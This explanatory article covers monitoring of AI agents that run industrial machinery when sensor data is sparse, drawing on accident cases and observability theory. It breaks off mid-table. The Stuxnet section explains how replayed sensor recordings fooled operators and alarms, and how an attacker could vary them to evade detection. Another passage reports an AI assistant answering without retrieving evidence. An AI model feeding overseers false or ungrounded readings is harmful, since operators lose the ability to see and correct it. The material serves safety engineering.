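# Monitoring AI agents that control machinery when sensor data is sparse

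## What is sparse telemetry, and why does it matter when AI runs machinery?

Telemetry is the set of measurements that a machine sends to the person or system supervising it, such as the level in a tank, the position of a valve or the temperature of a motor. Telemetry is sparse when, relative to what can go wrong, it has too few sensors or readings, or when its readings are too delayed, too noisy or too often lost. Remote pumping stations, pipelines and mines have long run on sparse telemetry, and their engineers managed partly because the equipment followed simple rules they had written. Companies have now begun to hand some of this work to AI agents, which here means software that uses a learned model to choose actions and issue commands to equipment, directly or through a controller. These agents work within operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers and networks that run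 physical processes. Someone still has to know whether the machine is safe, and with sparse telemetry that person may have only one reading from several minutes ago.

### The control loop

Most automatic machinery works as a loop. A sensor measures some property of a physical process, a controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a command, and an actuator (such as a pump, valve or motor) carries it out. This changes the process, and the sensor measures it again.

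For example, an AI agent might run the pump that fills a remote water tank with straight walls and a floor of 100 m². At the full inflow of 0.05 m³ a second, with no water flowing out, the level rises by 0.05 ÷ 100 = 0.0005 metres a second, or 3 cm a minute. The alarm level is 60 cm below the rim, so at that rate the tank overflows 20 minutes after the water reaches the alarm level. One gauge measures the level and reports it by radio to a control room.

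Here the gauge is the sensor, the pump is the actuator and the AI agent is the controller. A monitor is a program or device, separate from the agent, that checks during operation whether the machine is safe. A supervisor is the person responsible for watching the machine and intervening. The tank's monitor could be a simple float switch that cuts power to the pump, or a program in the control room that reads the radio gauge.

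A monitor can also sit between the agent and the actuator. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for process plants. A large language model suggests how to recover from a fault, and an external validator checks every suggestion against symbolic rules or a simulation before any equipment moves. The validator still has to know the plant's condition, because the same command can have different physical results in different circumstances and can't be judged on its own. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, calls this the "action-consequence gap". For example, ten minutes of pumping at full inflow raises the water in the tank by 30 cm, which is harmless when the tank is half empty but floods the site when the water is already 20 cm from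 the rim.

### Five kinds of sparseness

Some quantities have no sensor. The tank's gauge measures the level, but nothing measures the outflow or shows whether the pump is turning, so operators know only that the agent sent a start command. Equipment does not always do what it is commanded to do. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, replay an emergency shutdown from October 2025 in which the command to a compressor bleed valve fell from 100 to 40 while the valve's measured position stayed near 97. That valve had a position sensor, and the control system has a protection signal for this kind of disagreement between command and position. Without the sensor, the records would show the command to 40 but not that the valve had failed to move.

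Readings may also come too seldom, and how often is enough depends on how fast the process can go wrong. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system for hotel cooling that takes readings every five minutes. That is usually enough for rooms, which warm up slowly, but in five minutes the water in the tank can rise 15 cm, a quarter of the distance between the alarm level and the rim.

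Delay is a separate fault. If a gauge reported every second but each report took four minutes to arrive, the true level at full inflow would be 12 cm above the figure on the screen. Some reports never arrive, because radio links fade or batteries run down, and a display may keep showing the last value it received with no sign that it is out of date. Software sometimes fills in missing readings with estimates. In the hotel system, the forecasting program replaces a missing sensor reading with a value from that unit's own pattern at the same time of day over roughly the past three days. This is a sensible way to keep a forecast running, and Ali and colleagues keep the substituted values out of the stored pattern, but a supervisor who saw such a value without a label would take it for a measurement.

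A reading can also arrive on time and still be wrong. Averaging several readings reduces noise, which scatters them around the true value, but it doesn't remove bias, which shifts them all the same way. If the tank's gauge reads 20 cm low, the alarm sounds when the water is 40 cm from the rim, which leaves a little over 13 minutes before it overflows instead of 20. If the gauge reads 60 cm low, the alarm sounds just as the tank starts to overflow.

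These faults are hard to tell apart remotely. A flat line on the supervisor's screen can mean a steady level, a stuck gauge or a radio that stopped transmitting an hour ago.

### What AI agents are allowed to do

How much harm a gap in telemetry can do depends on the agent's authority. An agent that advises makes suggestions to a person, who decides. An agent that sets targets chooses values, called setpoints, for a conventional controller to maintain. For example, it might choose a water level of two metres, and the controller would start and stop the pump to keep the water there. An agent that acts directly sends commands to the actuator, as the agent at the tank does.

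In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) draw finer distinctions, with a separate class for models that plan or coordinate the work of several machines. They conclude that the more tightly a model is coupled to the fast control loop, the weaker the possible guarantees about the whole system. When the agent only sets targets, engineers can still prove that the controller underneath is stable and put fixed limits on the targets it accepts. Neither protection exists when the learned model drives the valve itself, unless somebody adds a separate safeguard.

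*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a more general scale, which grades agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. This carries over well to machinery, since a plant can limit a very capable agent to giving advice. But the user's role does not determine whether a conventional controller stands between the agent and the pump. An approver might be approving setpoints or valve commands, which carry quite different risks.

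Deployments in 2025 and 2026 cover much of this range. Fu and Gabriel describe an assistant, built by the turbine maker GE Vernova and used at two gas power plants, that only advises. After an emergency shutdown, engineers ask it which conditions in the plant's control logic could have produced the shutdown signal. The assistant searches a map of that logic, which at one site has 221,406 nodes across seven controllers, and a language model explains the result. The assistant can read alarms and archived plant data but cannot write to the control system.

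In October 2025, the automation company Yokogawa announced that several coordinated AI agents it had built were directly controlling a unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). The unit strips acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. It then connected them to the existing control system, keeping that system's safety functions, and extended their control in three phases. The company reports that use of steam and of amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, fell by 10 to 15 percent, power use fell by about 5 percent, and operators intervened manually far less often. These are a vendor's initial results, and a detailed evaluation is still under way. The announcement does not include what the agents measure or how often a safety function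 was triggered. Manual interventions could have fallen because control was steadier or because operators had stopped watching closely.

In the hotel system, a learned agent calculates a position for the chilled-water valve on each of 104 cooling units, but the software logs these commands without executing them, which engineers call running in shadow. Ali and colleagues state that they have not yet established any effect on comfort or energy use in a real building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes earlier live trials, reported in 2022, of an agent that set targets. The agent chose setpoints for the cooling plant of two commercial buildings and handed control back to the existing routine whenever none of its available actions was safe. That is a good rule, but at any moment it works only as well as the readings that show which actions are safe.

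The commercial product most similar to the tank example comes from the company RLCore. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* reports the vendor's claim that the tool can adjust chemical dosing, pump curves and blower speeds on its own. It is uncertain how quickly such products will spread. MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), an article sponsored by the industrial software company AVEVA, cites a survey in which 66 percent of manufacturers said they use or plan to use AI agents in their operations, but this figure combines current use with planned use. In the same article, AVEVA's product chief, Rob McGreevy, expects such agents mostly to advise for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only in narrow, highly repetitive tasks.

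### Why a learned agent makes the gaps matter more

An old-fashioned controller for the tank would follow a rule such as "start the pump below two metres, stop it above three". A supervisor who loses the radio link for ten minutes can use that rule to work out what the pump has probably been doing, which partly makes up for the missing measurement. There is no such rule for a learned agent, because its behaviour comes from training and nobody has written down what it will do for every reading. Language models are even harder to predict because developers usually build in some randomness, as CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) notes, and the same prompt can produce different answers.

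Many learned controllers are small networks that, once trained, always give the same output for the same input. An engineer with a copy of the network and a log of its inputs could replay every decision, which is a good reason to keep such logs. But replay explains a decision only afterwards, and the supervisor has no inputs to replay while the link is down. Replay also requires the exact version of the network that was running at the time, which can change. In the hotel system's design, the valve agent learns every night from the building's own records, and a new version replaces the old one if it scores well enough.

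Speed adds to the difficulty. A learned controller can issue a new command on every cycle, and many robot hazards, such as a collision or a loss of balance, develop faster than a person can respond, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves them to automatic protection on the machine itself. Language models, by contrast, may take seconds or minutes to answer, and the process keeps moving while they do. Du and Chan treat that waiting time as one more delay in the loop, and a failed call to the model as a lost message, after which the previous setting stays in force. The level in the tank changes by 1.5 cm in the 30 seconds a model might need to answer, which hardly matters, but a model that slow could not steer a moving vehicle. Mistakes are also harder to undo than in software. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts an agent that makes reversible code commits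 to a repository with one that sends irreversible control commands to an industrial chemical process.

A faulty sensor can also mislead the monitor. If the tank's only gauge reads too low, the agent goes on pumping, and a monitor that reads the same gauge finds nothing wrong. A second monitor on the same radio feed would miss the error too. Even separate instruments can be disabled by a single fault if they share a power supply, a calibration procedure or a communication link. Ali and colleagues propose a design principle to address this, "verify with an instrument the system cannot touch". They plan to apply it to energy savings, which they will judge from metered consumption and a separate statistical model that takes no signal from the valve agent. A daily energy figure would come far too late to prevent an overflow, but the principle also applies to safety, and a float switch wired directly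 to the pump's power supply would satisfy it.

The agent may also report on its own work. If an operator asks a language model whether the tank is filling normally, its fluent answer may be based on a fresh reading, a stale one or none. In testing, Fu and Gabriel found that an earlier version of their assistant, which let the model decide what to look up, occasionally answered questions about the plant's logic without retrieving anything. In the version now at the power plants, fixed software always retrieves the evidence and displays it next to the model's explanation, and the model cannot alter that evidence. The explanation can still be wrong, but an engineer can check it against the evidence.

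### Working out what happened afterwards

Operators need records after an incident as well as during one, and many sites may not have them. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that too many industrial organisations cannot determine what happened, when or why after a cyberattack, a malfunction or an operating error. Some, he says, rely on office-network monitoring that does not cover their operational technology (OT), and others have invested very little in monitoring it. He expects AI to make this worse by adding layers of automated decisions to plants that already lack visibility. He cites the December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites as evidence that attackers have reached the kind of equipment AI is meant to optimise.

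Robert Lee is chief executive of Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. He does not say how many organisations "too many" is. He does cite a Dragos report in which organisations with comprehensive OT visibility took an average of 5 days to detect and contain ransomware, compared with an industry average of 42. Firms that pay for thorough monitoring probably also have more security staff and better backups, so monitoring is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

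The problem he describes can occur with a single tank. Suppose the tank overflows one night and the only surviving record is the list of commands the agent sent. An investigator can see that the agent told the pump to run, but the list would look the same whether the gauge read low, the reading came late, or the agent chose badly on good data.

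## What has happened when operators could not see a machine's true condition?

Loss of view occurs when equipment keeps running but its operators no longer receive true readings. It played a part in several of the best-documented industrial accidents and attacks of the past fifty years, with a different cause each time. People and conventional automation ran the equipment in the five incidents described here, but the incidents are still relevant to AI agents, which depend on the same kinds of gauges, switches and radio links.

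### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) of coolant escaped, over a third of what the system held.

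The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the valve had also stuck open a year earlier, and the plant had added the light in response. But the light showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. Unlike the engineers in Fu and Gabriel's turbine case, the operators had no sensor for the valve's actual position.

They also had no gauge that showed whether water covered the reactor core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that the vessel around the core was always full in normal operation, so a water-level instrument seemed unnecessary. The operators relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that regulates the system's pressure. In normal operation, a high pressurizer level meant that the core was covered. During the leak, however, steam formed elsewhere in the system, and the pressurizer level stayed high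 while the core lost water. The operators believed the system had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were adding more, and part of the core melted.

Some of the instruments were working correctly. *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the industry, describes how sensors at the core's outlet went above the top of their range, 700°F (371°C), about 32 minutes into the accident. The staff attributed this to failed instruments. Pumps had meanwhile been removing water from the reactor building for nearly half an hour, and nobody asked where it was coming from. A position sensor on the valve would have revealed the fault at once. Without one, the operators could have found it by comparing signals they already had, but only if they had first doubted the light.

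### Texas City: a level gauge beyond its range

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that included a 52-metre-tall distillation tower. The instrument that measured the tower's liquid level covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigated the accident, later calculated how much liquid the tower had contained and compared this with the instrument's readings.

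| Time | Instrument reading | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The level rose by 28 metres in under two hours while the reading went down. The instrument measured the apparent weight of a displacer, a solid body hanging in the liquid. As liquid rises around the displacer, buoyancy supports more of its weight, and the instrument converts that change into a level. Once the liquid covers the displacer completely, adding more liquid no longer affects the reading, which then changes only if the liquid's density changes.

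In the CSB's tests, a fully covered displacer read 100 percent in liquid with a specific gravity (its density relative to water) of 0.705. By the time the tower overflowed, the furnace had heated the liquid at its base to about 300°F (150°C), which lowered the specific gravity to about 0.55. That is 78 percent of 0.705, and the instrument showed 78 percent. With the displacer fully covered, the reading changed with the liquid's temperature instead of its level, and it fell as the liquid got hotter. The data sheet for calibrating the instrument dated from 1975, when the tower held a different fluid.

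The operator at the control board watched the level reading fall for over three hours and believed it. This was reasonable, because in his experience the level did drop as a tower warmed up. The first high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m., but crews routinely filled the tower past that point during startups, so it did not alert him to anything unusual. A second alarm, on a separate switch, should have sounded when the liquid reached 2.4 metres, but its parts were worn and misaligned, and it never sounded. The operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had fallen. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years.

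Comparing inflow with outflow would have exposed the error even with every level instrument out of action. From about 9:51 a.m., liquid flowed into the tower at some 20,000 barrels a day. The outlet valve was shut, and the CSB concluded that probably nothing was leaving, although a faulty flow reading showed about 4,100 barrels a day going out. Even if that reading had been correct, about 105 cubic metres of liquid would have been accumulating in the unit every hour, which is hard to reconcile with a falling level. But the control system displayed inflow and outflow on separate screens and did not calculate the balance. According to the CSB, the same weakness had contributed to explosions at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994. British regulators had afterwards recommended that control systems show an overview of the process and, where appropriate, summaries of inflows and outflows.

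The operator eventually worried about the lack of outflow and began to open the outlet valve at 12:42 p.m. By then, this made things worse for a while, because the liquid that started to leave at 12:59 was hot and warmed the incoming liquid through a heat exchanger. The contents of the tower expanded and, at 1:14 p.m., spilled over the top into the pipes leading to the relief valves. About 196,500 litres went through those valves into a disposal drum with a stack open to the air. The drum's alarm also failed to sound, because its float had a hole in it. Technicians tested that alarm every six months, but usually by pushing the float up with a rod, a test that a leaking float would pass. The vapour ignited at 1:20 p.m., and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

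The liquid had been above the instrument's range since before 5 a.m., and the dangerous filling lasted about three and a half hours. Staff had already reported that the level instrument and the sight glass needed repair, but supervisors decided there was too little time to fix the instrument before the restart. On the day before the explosion, a supervisor stopped the alarm checks for the same reason, then initialled the procedure to mark them complete. The CSB also blamed understaffing and fatigue, as the operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

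An AI agent would not have been tired, and very simple software could have compared the flows continuously. But an agent trained on earlier startups might have learned, as the operator had, that a falling level is normal while the tower heats up.

### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a disabled switch

Nine months later, an accident at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London, began much like the overflow of the water tank. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres, with petrol. The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. and, according to The Independent, showed the tank about two-thirds full. The tank overflowed at 5:37, and the vapour exploded just after 6:01.

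*Buncefield* (2011), by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators responsible for major industrial hazards, explains why nobody in the control room noticed the level rising in Tank 912. The tank had three high-level alarms, but all of them relied on the stuck gauge. The supervisors were used to working to the alarms, so they took silence to mean that nothing needed doing. The control room had only one screen for gauge data, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack, behind four others.

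An independent high-level switch should also have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, whatever the gauge showed. Staff could test the switch by lifting a lever, and a padlock was supposed to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The installer apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. Without the padlock, the lever could drop into a position that disabled the switch. A successful test could therefore leave the tank unprotected while giving staff more reason to think it was safe.

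The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the end of August, roughly once a week. Supervisors sometimes got it working again by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called in the maintenance contractor, which never properly identified the cause. The site's electronic defects log did not include these failures, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

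As at Texas City, comparing the level reading with the flow would have helped. Petrol arrived at 550 cubic metres an hour until shortly before the explosion, when the rate rose to 900. At the lower rate, ten minutes of filling adds about 92 cubic metres, or 1.5 percent of the tank's capacity, so the flat line should soon have looked suspicious. But the supervisors had no independent way to tell how fast petrol was flowing through that pipeline, or whether it was flowing at all. A steady level might also be genuine, because a tank could supply road tankers while it filled from a pipeline.

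The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a cruder check that needed no flow reading. An operator could enter in the gauge system what a tank was meant to be doing, such as filling, and the system could raise an alarm if the level did something else. Apparently nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night. The COMAH Competent Authority says only later versions of the system had such an alarm. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on what the site had available, but in either case no working alarm checked whether the level was rising as the tank filled.

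Over 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers waiting to load and members of the public outside the depot noticed it first. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days.

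A stuck gauge produces a flat line that someone might question. A constant bias is harder to notice because the gauge's readings still rise and fall normally, and the error cannot be detected from those readings alone.

### Stuxnet: a recording of normal operation

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, deliberately misled people, whereas the instruments in the previous three cases did so by accident. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, according to Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program*. The plant used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed. The most detailed account of how the software was meant to affect them is *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017), by the German control-system security consultant Ralph Langner.

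The software sat between the sensors and the plant's own control program. Before interfering with the process, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then replayed them in a loop throughout the attack. The legitimate control program kept running, but with the recording as its input. The control room's screens would therefore have suggested normal operation, and any software alarms would have stayed silent because they received the same false values.

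Replayed sensor data is harder to detect than a stuck gauge because the readings keep changing. But a 21-second loop repeats about 170 times an hour, and noise in real measurements almost never repeats exactly, so software that checked for exact repetition might have caught the replay. An attacker who expected such a check could vary the recording. The reading on a gauge with its own wiring and display, checked by someone standing next to the machine, would have been much harder to fake.

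Of the five cases, Stuxnet provides the weakest evidence about what operators experienced. Langner and his team spent three years privately analyzing the code and showed how the attack was intended to work. Unlike the CSB's official investigators at Texas City, they had no access to the plant's records or staff. The code alone is not enough to determine how long the deception lasted or how many centrifuges the attack destroyed.

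### Poland: generation without a link

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged communication equipment at the unmanned substations that connect at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland to the grid. Distribution system operators, the companies that run the regional electricity networks, normally monitor and control the farms remotely through these substations. After the attack they could do neither, but the farms kept generating electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* published in January 2026 by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team.

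Here the operators had no readings at all. This is safer in one respect than having false but normal-looking readings, because it is less likely to reassure operators wrongly. But they could no longer check a site's condition or send it commands over the usual link. In two cases the attackers also shut down protection relays, devices that detect electrical faults and isolate them. A farm can keep generating without some of its protection, and its output may look unchanged from a distance. To learn the site's true condition, an operator would need a source that did not depend on the damaged equipment, such as a site visit or a separately connected meter.

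Each site remained out of contact until engineers restored its equipment, and the attackers had taken steps to slow that work. The national grid stayed stable, and analyses cited by CERT Polska indicate that it would have done so even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. The harm was limited partly because the farms made up a small share of the system.

In a second incident that morning, operators could see what had happened but mistook the cause. At about 7 a.m. a steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down at a plant that supplies heat to around 50,000 people. Maintenance was under way, and the plant's staff assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, established that it was an attack. The attacker was active in the plant's network from about 5:30 until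 about 10:10, and so was still there when the staff began recovery work at around 7:30. The staff restored the plant quickly, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. But resetting the controllers erased their logs, and the investigation took more than three months.

### What incident records leave out

The plant had reported its shutdown to CERT Polska for information only. The shutdown became known as a cyberattack because the team had heard about the wind and solar farms and investigated in case the events were related. On an ordinary day, it might have been recorded as a contractor's error and never corrected. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) was the first public disclosure, more than seven months after the event.

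Public records are selective in other ways. Investigators spend years on explosions and meltdowns, and far less time on a gauge that sticks and frees itself. The 14 earlier gauge failures at Buncefield became public only because the fifteenth ended in a fire. Attackers destroy logs, as do people trying to get a plant working again. There is also no count of the hours during which gauges misread and nothing happened, and without one nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster from a handful of cases.

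The records are even less informative about rates for AI. No learned agent controlled the equipment at Three Mile Island, Texas City, Buncefield or Natanz, and CERT Polska describes conventional control equipment at the Polish substations. The incidents involving Cruise's and Waymo's driverless cars concern learned software, but incidents with cars on public roads are a poor guide to incidents at petrol tanks. Some causes in the older cases, such as fatigue and hidden windows on a screen, would affect an agent differently or not at all.

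In four of the five cases, people had a signal that looked reassuring. At three of the sites, another measurement or visible sign contradicted it well before the worst harm. These cases are a better guide to how an AI agent could be misled than to how often it would be, because a covered displacer or a disabled switch misleads any operator, human or AI, that relies on it.

| Type of failure | Incident | What people relied on | What was true | How long it lasted | What could have exposed it |
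|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command shown instead of position | Three Mile Island | Light indicating a closed valve | Valve stuck open | 2 h 22 min | Position sensor on the valve |
| Instrument outside its range | Texas City | Low, falling level | Tower nearly full, then overflowing | About 3.5 h after the restart | Comparison of inflow and outflow |
| Stuck gauge, with backup disabled | Buncefield | Steady level and silent alarms | Tank filling, then overflowing | About 2.5 h to overflow | Alarm comparing level with filling; working switch |
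| False readings replayed | Stuxnet | Normal values on screen | Attack altering the process | Not known | Gauge independent of the controller |
| Link lost while equipment runs | Polish wind and solar farms | No remote readings | Farms still generating | Until engineers restored each site | Separate link or site visit |

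## What must be measured, and how often, to know a machine's condition?

At Texas City and Buncefield, comparing flow with level would have shown that a trusted gauge was wrong. Control theory can show in advance which faults such comparisons will and won't reveal. It starts from the machine's state, meaning the quantities, such as level, speed or temperature, that together with future inputs determine how the machine will behave. A machine is observable if someone can work out its state from its measurements and inputs. The theorems concern simplified machines, and the remote water tank is simple enough to check most of them by hand.

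### The rank test

The standard model of a machine consists of two equations:

x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Here x is a list of n state quantities and x′ is their rate of change. The list u contains the known inputs, such as a metered inflow, and y contains the sensor readings. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the inputs change it, and C how the sensor readings depend on the state. The model is linear, so doubling both the state and the inputs doubles the rate of change and the sensor readings.

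Rudolf Kálmán introduced observability in 1960, and engineers still use his test for it. Because the inputs are known, an engineer can calculate their effect on the readings and subtract it. The remaining readings equal Cx, their rate of change equals CAx, the rate of change of that equals CA²x, and so on. Each expression gives equations for the unknown x. The test stacks C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix and finds its rank, which is the number of independent rows. The machine is observable if and only if the rank is n, meaning that the readings and their successive rates of change supply as many independent equations as there are unknowns. Going beyond CAⁿ⁻¹ never helps, because every higher power of A is a combination of the lower ones.

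Suppose the tank has an accurate level gauge and a meter on the inflow u, and water leaves at a constant rate that nobody measures. The two unknowns are the level h and the outflow d. The floor area is 100 m², so h′ = (u − d)/100, and d′ = 0 because the outflow is constant. The gauge responds only to the level, so C is the row (1, 0), and multiplying it by A gives the row (0, −0.01). These rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and the outflow can be calculated from how fast the level changes. If the level would rise 3 cm a minute at full inflow with no outflow, but the gauge shows a rise of 1 cm, the missing 2 cm over 100 m² is an outflow of about 0.033 m³ a second.

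Now suppose that meters measure both flows accurately but the gauge has a constant bias b. The unknowns are h and b, and the gauge reads h + b, so C is (1, 1). Neither unknown affects any rate of change, so A is all zeros and CA is (0, 0). The rank is 1. A true level of 2 metres with an accurate gauge produces the same readings as a true level of 2.2 metres with a gauge that reads 20 cm low, however long the record is. No software, including any AI model, can use those readings to tell the two cases apart.

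The problem is that the tank accumulates whatever flows in. Bageshwar and Borrelli note in *Observer Pole Placement Limitations for a Class of Offset-Free Model Predictive Controllers* that an estimator can separate a constant sensor bias from the state only if the plant has no such accumulating quantities. If the tank had an open drain, water would leave faster at higher levels, so the true level would affect its own rate of change. An engineer who knew how the drain behaved could then calculate the bias. This would be slow, though, because in Bageshwar and Borrelli's one-state example, the standard estimator always has a component that settles more slowly than the plant, whatever noise level the designer assumes.

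*Offset free model predictive control* (2020) gives a general form of the rank condition for constant unknowns. The tank's unknown outflow meets this condition, but the gauge bias does not. The condition also means that an estimator can recover no more constant unknowns than there are sensors. With one level gauge, an engineer can solve for a steady outflow or, in a tank with a drain, a gauge bias, but not both.

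Known flows can expose a stuck gauge, however. If meters show 0.05 m³ a second coming in and nothing going out, a reading that stays flat is 3 cm too low after a minute. But if the outflow is unmetered, a stuck gauge looks the same as an accurate gauge on a tank that is emptying as fast as it fills. This was the case with the stuck gauge at Buncefield. The check also fails when the pump is off and every valve is shut, because a working gauge then gives a flat line too.

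"Known input" must mean the physical input, not the command. If the agent commands a pump to start but the pump doesn't turn, a calculation based on the command subtracts inflow that never occurred and falsely indicates a leak.

A supervisor doesn't always need to know the whole state. If the tank had two unmetered outlets, the supervisor could infer only their combined flow from the level gauge, and the full rank test would fail. The combined flow is still enough to predict when the tank will overflow. Engineers call the ability to infer just the needed quantities functional observability. Testing for this weaker property is often more useful for a monitor, because it covers only the quantities that determine whether the machine is in danger.

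### How much noise blurs the answer

Rank gives a yes or no, and a yes can be worthless in practice. The observability Gramian, named after the mathematician Jørgen Gram, measures how good the answer is. Over a period T it is the matrix

W = ∫₀ᵀ e^(Aᵀt) CᵀC e^(At) dt

where Aᵀ and Cᵀ are A and C with rows and columns exchanged, and e^(At) describes how the state evolves over time t. For separate readings a sum replaces the integral. Roughly, W adds up how strongly the sensors respond to each part of the starting state. If some combination of the unknowns has no effect on the sensors, W has a zero eigenvalue and the rank test fails. If a combination has only a tiny effect, W has an eigenvalue close to zero, the machine passes the rank test, and a little noise ruins the estimate. For readings with independent noise of variance σ², the best unbiased estimate has error variances given by σ²W⁻¹.

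If each level reading from the tank with unknown outflow has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, eleven readings spread over one minute give the outflow with a standard error of 0.016 m³ a second, or 32 percent of the full inflow. Spreading eleven readings over ten minutes reduces the error to about 3 percent. Taking 101 readings in those ten minutes reduces it only a little further, to about 1 percent. A site that wants to find leaks therefore often gains more from keeping a longer record than from buying a faster gauge.

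The longer record also has a drawback, because the calculation assumes that the outflow stays constant throughout. If a valve opens eight minutes into a ten-minute record, the estimate reflects only part of the change, and the error could matter when the water is near the rim.

### Sensors that are simply wrong

Unlike noise, the errors of a failed or hacked sensor need not be random. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) worked out how many such sensors a supervisor can tolerate. They assume that up to q sensors are wrong and can give any reading, that the supervisor does not know which ones they are, and that the same sensors stay wrong throughout the record.

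Their condition is that any two different states of the machine must at some point produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. To see why, suppose only 2q sensors can tell two states apart, and divide those sensors into two groups of q. If the first group's readings match one state and the second group's match the other, the supervisor can attribute the conflict to errors in either group and has no grounds for choosing between them. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, restate the condition in terms of the rank test, requiring that the machine remain observable after any 2q sensors are removed.

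With identical level gauges on the tank, the number of faults that can be corrected depends only on the number of gauges. If two gauges read 2.0 and 2.6 metres, at least one is wrong, but there is no way to tell which from the readings. If three gauges read 2.0, 2.0 and 2.6 metres, and at most one is wrong, the faulty gauge is the one reading 2.6. Correcting two faults takes five gauges. In general, no method can correct faults in half or more of the sensors.

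Fawzi and colleagues also prove that in almost every linear system, faults can be corrected in the maximum number of sensors, just under half. "Almost every" refers to matrices filled with arbitrary numbers, in which every sensor responds at least slightly to everything. The matrices for real plants contain many exact zeros, because some sensors don't respond at all to some quantities. A tank with one level gauge and four thermometers has five sensors, but the thermometers may reveal nothing about the level, so the number of correctable level faults is zero instead of two.

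An ideal program would recover the state by searching for the smallest set of faulty sensors that could explain the record, but this search quickly becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows. Fawzi and colleagues instead minimise the total size of the disagreements, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. Their method succeeds under a stricter condition, that any q sensors together respond less strongly to any difference between states than all the others combined. For three gauges read at a single moment, it returns the middle reading, which many plants already use.

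These results need two corrections before anyone applies them to real sensors, the first of which is for noise. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) explains that the 2q condition guarantees exact recovery only when the working sensors are free of noise. With noise, a faulty sensor can go unnoticed if its error is smaller than the usual scatter. Shoukry and Tabuada measure the margin with the restricted eigenvalue, which plays roughly the same role for faulty sensors as the Gramian's smallest eigenvalue does for working ones.

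Shared causes, such as a faulty calibration procedure, are the more serious problem. Since q is the number of wrong sensors, whatever the cause, a single mistake can raise q to three, with all three gauges showing the same wrong level. Three different kinds of instrument can therefore protect a tank better than three copies of the best one.

Fawzi and colleagues also show that, in their linear setting, if any controller can stabilise a plant despite q faulty sensors, an estimator can recover the plant's state from the same sensors. So an agent can't reliably stabilise a plant when sensor faults make its state impossible to reconstruct. They also consider a plant whose local controller has trustworthy wired sensors, while a remote supervisor receives readings over vulnerable radio links. The local controller can use a suitable control rule to make it easier for the supervisor to recover the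 state, because feedback links the plant's quantities so that every sensor responds to all of them. The supervisor must know the rule to benefit, but a learned agent that retrains every night, like the one designed for the hotel cooling system, has no fixed rule to include in the calculation.

### Choosing which sensors to add

These tests let an engineer compare sensors before buying any. The table applies them to the tank, assuming that the flow meters are accurate and that at most one level gauge is faulty.

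| Sensors on the tank | Constant outflow | Constant gauge bias | Gauge stuck while the tank fills |
|---|---|---|---|
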